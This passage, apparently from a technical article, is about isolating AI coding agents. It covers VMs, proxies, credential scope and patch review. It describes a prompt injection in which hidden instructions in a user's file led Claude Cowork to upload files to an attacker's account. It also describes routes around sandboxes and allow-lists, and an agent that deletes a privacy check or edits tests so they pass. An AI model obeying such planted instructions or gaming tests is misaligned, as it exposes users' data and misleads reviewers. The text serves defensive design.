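Most agents don't need a graphics processor in the virtual machine, because the model runs on its provider's servers. Box treats a call to the model like any other outbound connection and keeps the access key on the host. The company has to trust the provider with the shop's code, since the agent sends the model whatever it needs to read.

The agent loop can run inside or outside the virtual machine. Anthropic first put it inside for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, but the agent stopped responding whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The company moved the loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It reports little loss of security, because the virtual machine still limits what that code can reach.

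This holds only if the loop can't run the model's commands on the host. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. A persuasive prompt or a careless approval can make that process run a command outside the sandbox. Even reading the model's text can be risky if the software that reads it has a flaw, so OpenAI now also requires stronger isolation for software that a model's output could compromise.

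Some jobs do need a graphics processor, for example if the company runs its own model or the agent's code trains a neural network. The simplest method is *direct assignment*, which gives one virtual machine the whole device behind an IOMMU, as in the car. The agent's code can then send the device any command.

A graphics processor's memory may still hold one customer's data after the host destroys that customer's virtual machine and starts the next customer's. Before reassigning the device, the host has to reset it, clear its memory and check that nobody has changed its firmware. If the host can't do this reliably, each customer needs a separate device. Sharing one device between virtual machines at the same time also brings back interference and timing channels.

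If only the model needs the graphics processor, the designer can put the model and the processor in a separate virtual machine that accepts text requests from the agent's machine. The agent's code then never controls the device. The model server still has to treat each request as untrusted, because an intruder in the agent's machine could have written it.

### What a permitted service can reach

A list of permitted hosts restricts where an agent can send requests, but not what those requests do. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers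 were on the list.

Anthropic now describes each entry on a list of permitted addresses as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that address. Anthropic stopped the agent from uploading to other people's accounts by adding a second proxy, which accepts only the access token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy doesn't limit what the agent can do with the user's own account.

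The placeholder for the shop's token has the same weakness. The agent can't steal the token but can still use it for anything the token allows. In an example from *Aegis OS* (2026), an agent with a token restricted to the code-hosting service GitHub uses it to publish private code on a public GitHub page.

Permitted services can also contact other systems. Ghosh warns that a service supplying packages for the Go programming language fetches them from whatever address the package's name contains. An agent could use it to pass data to a host that isn't on the list. Similarly, if the shop's token can start the company's build server, and the build server can publish a new version of the shop, the agent can publish one even though its virtual machine has no connection to the shop.

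The designer can find such paths by listing every action that each credential permits, then every system those actions can affect, and continuing until the list stops growing. The usual remedy is a narrower credential, such as a token that can only read one project. A policy point can also inspect requests. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. Blocking writes doesn't prevent every leak, because an agent can put data in the address of a read request.

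The policy point needs especially careful testing. Anthropic says that its hypervisors and other established isolation tools have been dependable, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw in how Docker's microVM sandboxes handled credentials on the host. An altered add-on could send a user's keys to a destination the user hadn't approved, without the agent leaving its virtual machine. Docker fixed the flaw in November 2026.

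Ghosh tested Box's handling of untrusted data with 15 fuzzers and fixed the nine faults they found, most of them in the proxy. The worst fault could have sent a real credential to the wrong site. All 13 tests of the complete system passed, but each covered only one scripted case. Nobody has yet tested Box with a capable agent that is trying to get out.

### Code that runs outside the virtual machine

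Suppose the shop's test fails because the order page is too slow. The agent makes the page faster by removing the check that limits customers to their own orders. The test passes, the company merges the change, and the shop's server runs it with access to every customer's orders. Any customer can now read other customers' addresses, even though the virtual machine worked as intended.

This is a value failure that left through a declared channel, so isolation can't prevent it. Designers of agent sandboxes usually acknowledge this limit. NVIDIA states that its guidance doesn't address risks from inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. Abdollahi and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent's output is correct or that the agent won't misuse permitted services. Ghosh notes that Box's signed log doesn't prove that a job was correct or harmless.

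Some changes can take effect before anyone has reviewed the code. A project may contain instructions that a build server follows as soon as it receives the files, or settings that a programming tool loads when someone opens the folder. Anthropic fixed faults in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user agreed to trust the project. NVIDIA advises that an agent should never be able to change its tools' configuration files, even with approval, and that a person should edit them directly.

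Box returns the agent's work as a *patch*, a list of changes to files. It treats the patch as untrusted data, checks that the standard tool would interpret it the same way, and decides on every file before writing any. Changes to build instructions and similar files need separate consent.

Testing the patch also means running the agent's code, so the tests need a sandbox too. Ghosh's example for build servers divides the work into three jobs:

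1. The first runs the agent in a microVM and has access to the key for the model.
2. The second runs the code the agent wrote and has no secrets to steal.
3. The third has permission to change the project and runs none of the project's code.

### What checks at the exit catch

People are not very reliable at checking an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests became more frequent. The approval rate doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the requests may have been harmless. A sandbox can make many of these requests unnecessary. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, requests fell by 84%. Reviewers who don't have to approve every command have more time to read the finished patch.

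Automatic checks also miss things. Anthropic uses a second model to judge Claude Code's commands, which stops about 83% of the actions that go beyond what the user asked for and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions went too far, the check would stop about eight of them and block about four harmless actions. It is useful as an extra layer, but an intruder who can keep trying needs to get past it only once. These figures cover actions during a job and don't measure how many faulty patches a reviewer would catch. A second model that reviews a patch may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it, as the voting networks in a car may.

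Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. The shop's test measured speed, so it passed when the agent removed the privacy check. An agent can also edit a test to make it pass. The company should therefore keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them, and include tests of what the shop must never do, such as showing one customer another's orders.

Limited permissions work even if nobody notices the fault. If the database gives the order page only the logged-in customer's records, removing the check from the page doesn't expose anyone else's. The company can also release the new version to a small share of customers first and keep the old version ready. Like the permitted temperature range in the car's cabin, these limits let the agent be wrong without doing serious harm.

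Such limits are hardest to apply when the code needs the power that makes it dangerous. If the agent changes the rules that decide which records each customer may see, the database will enforce the new rules even if they are wrong. Such changes need a reviewer who understands the rules well enough to write them, so the company saves less by giving the work to an agent.
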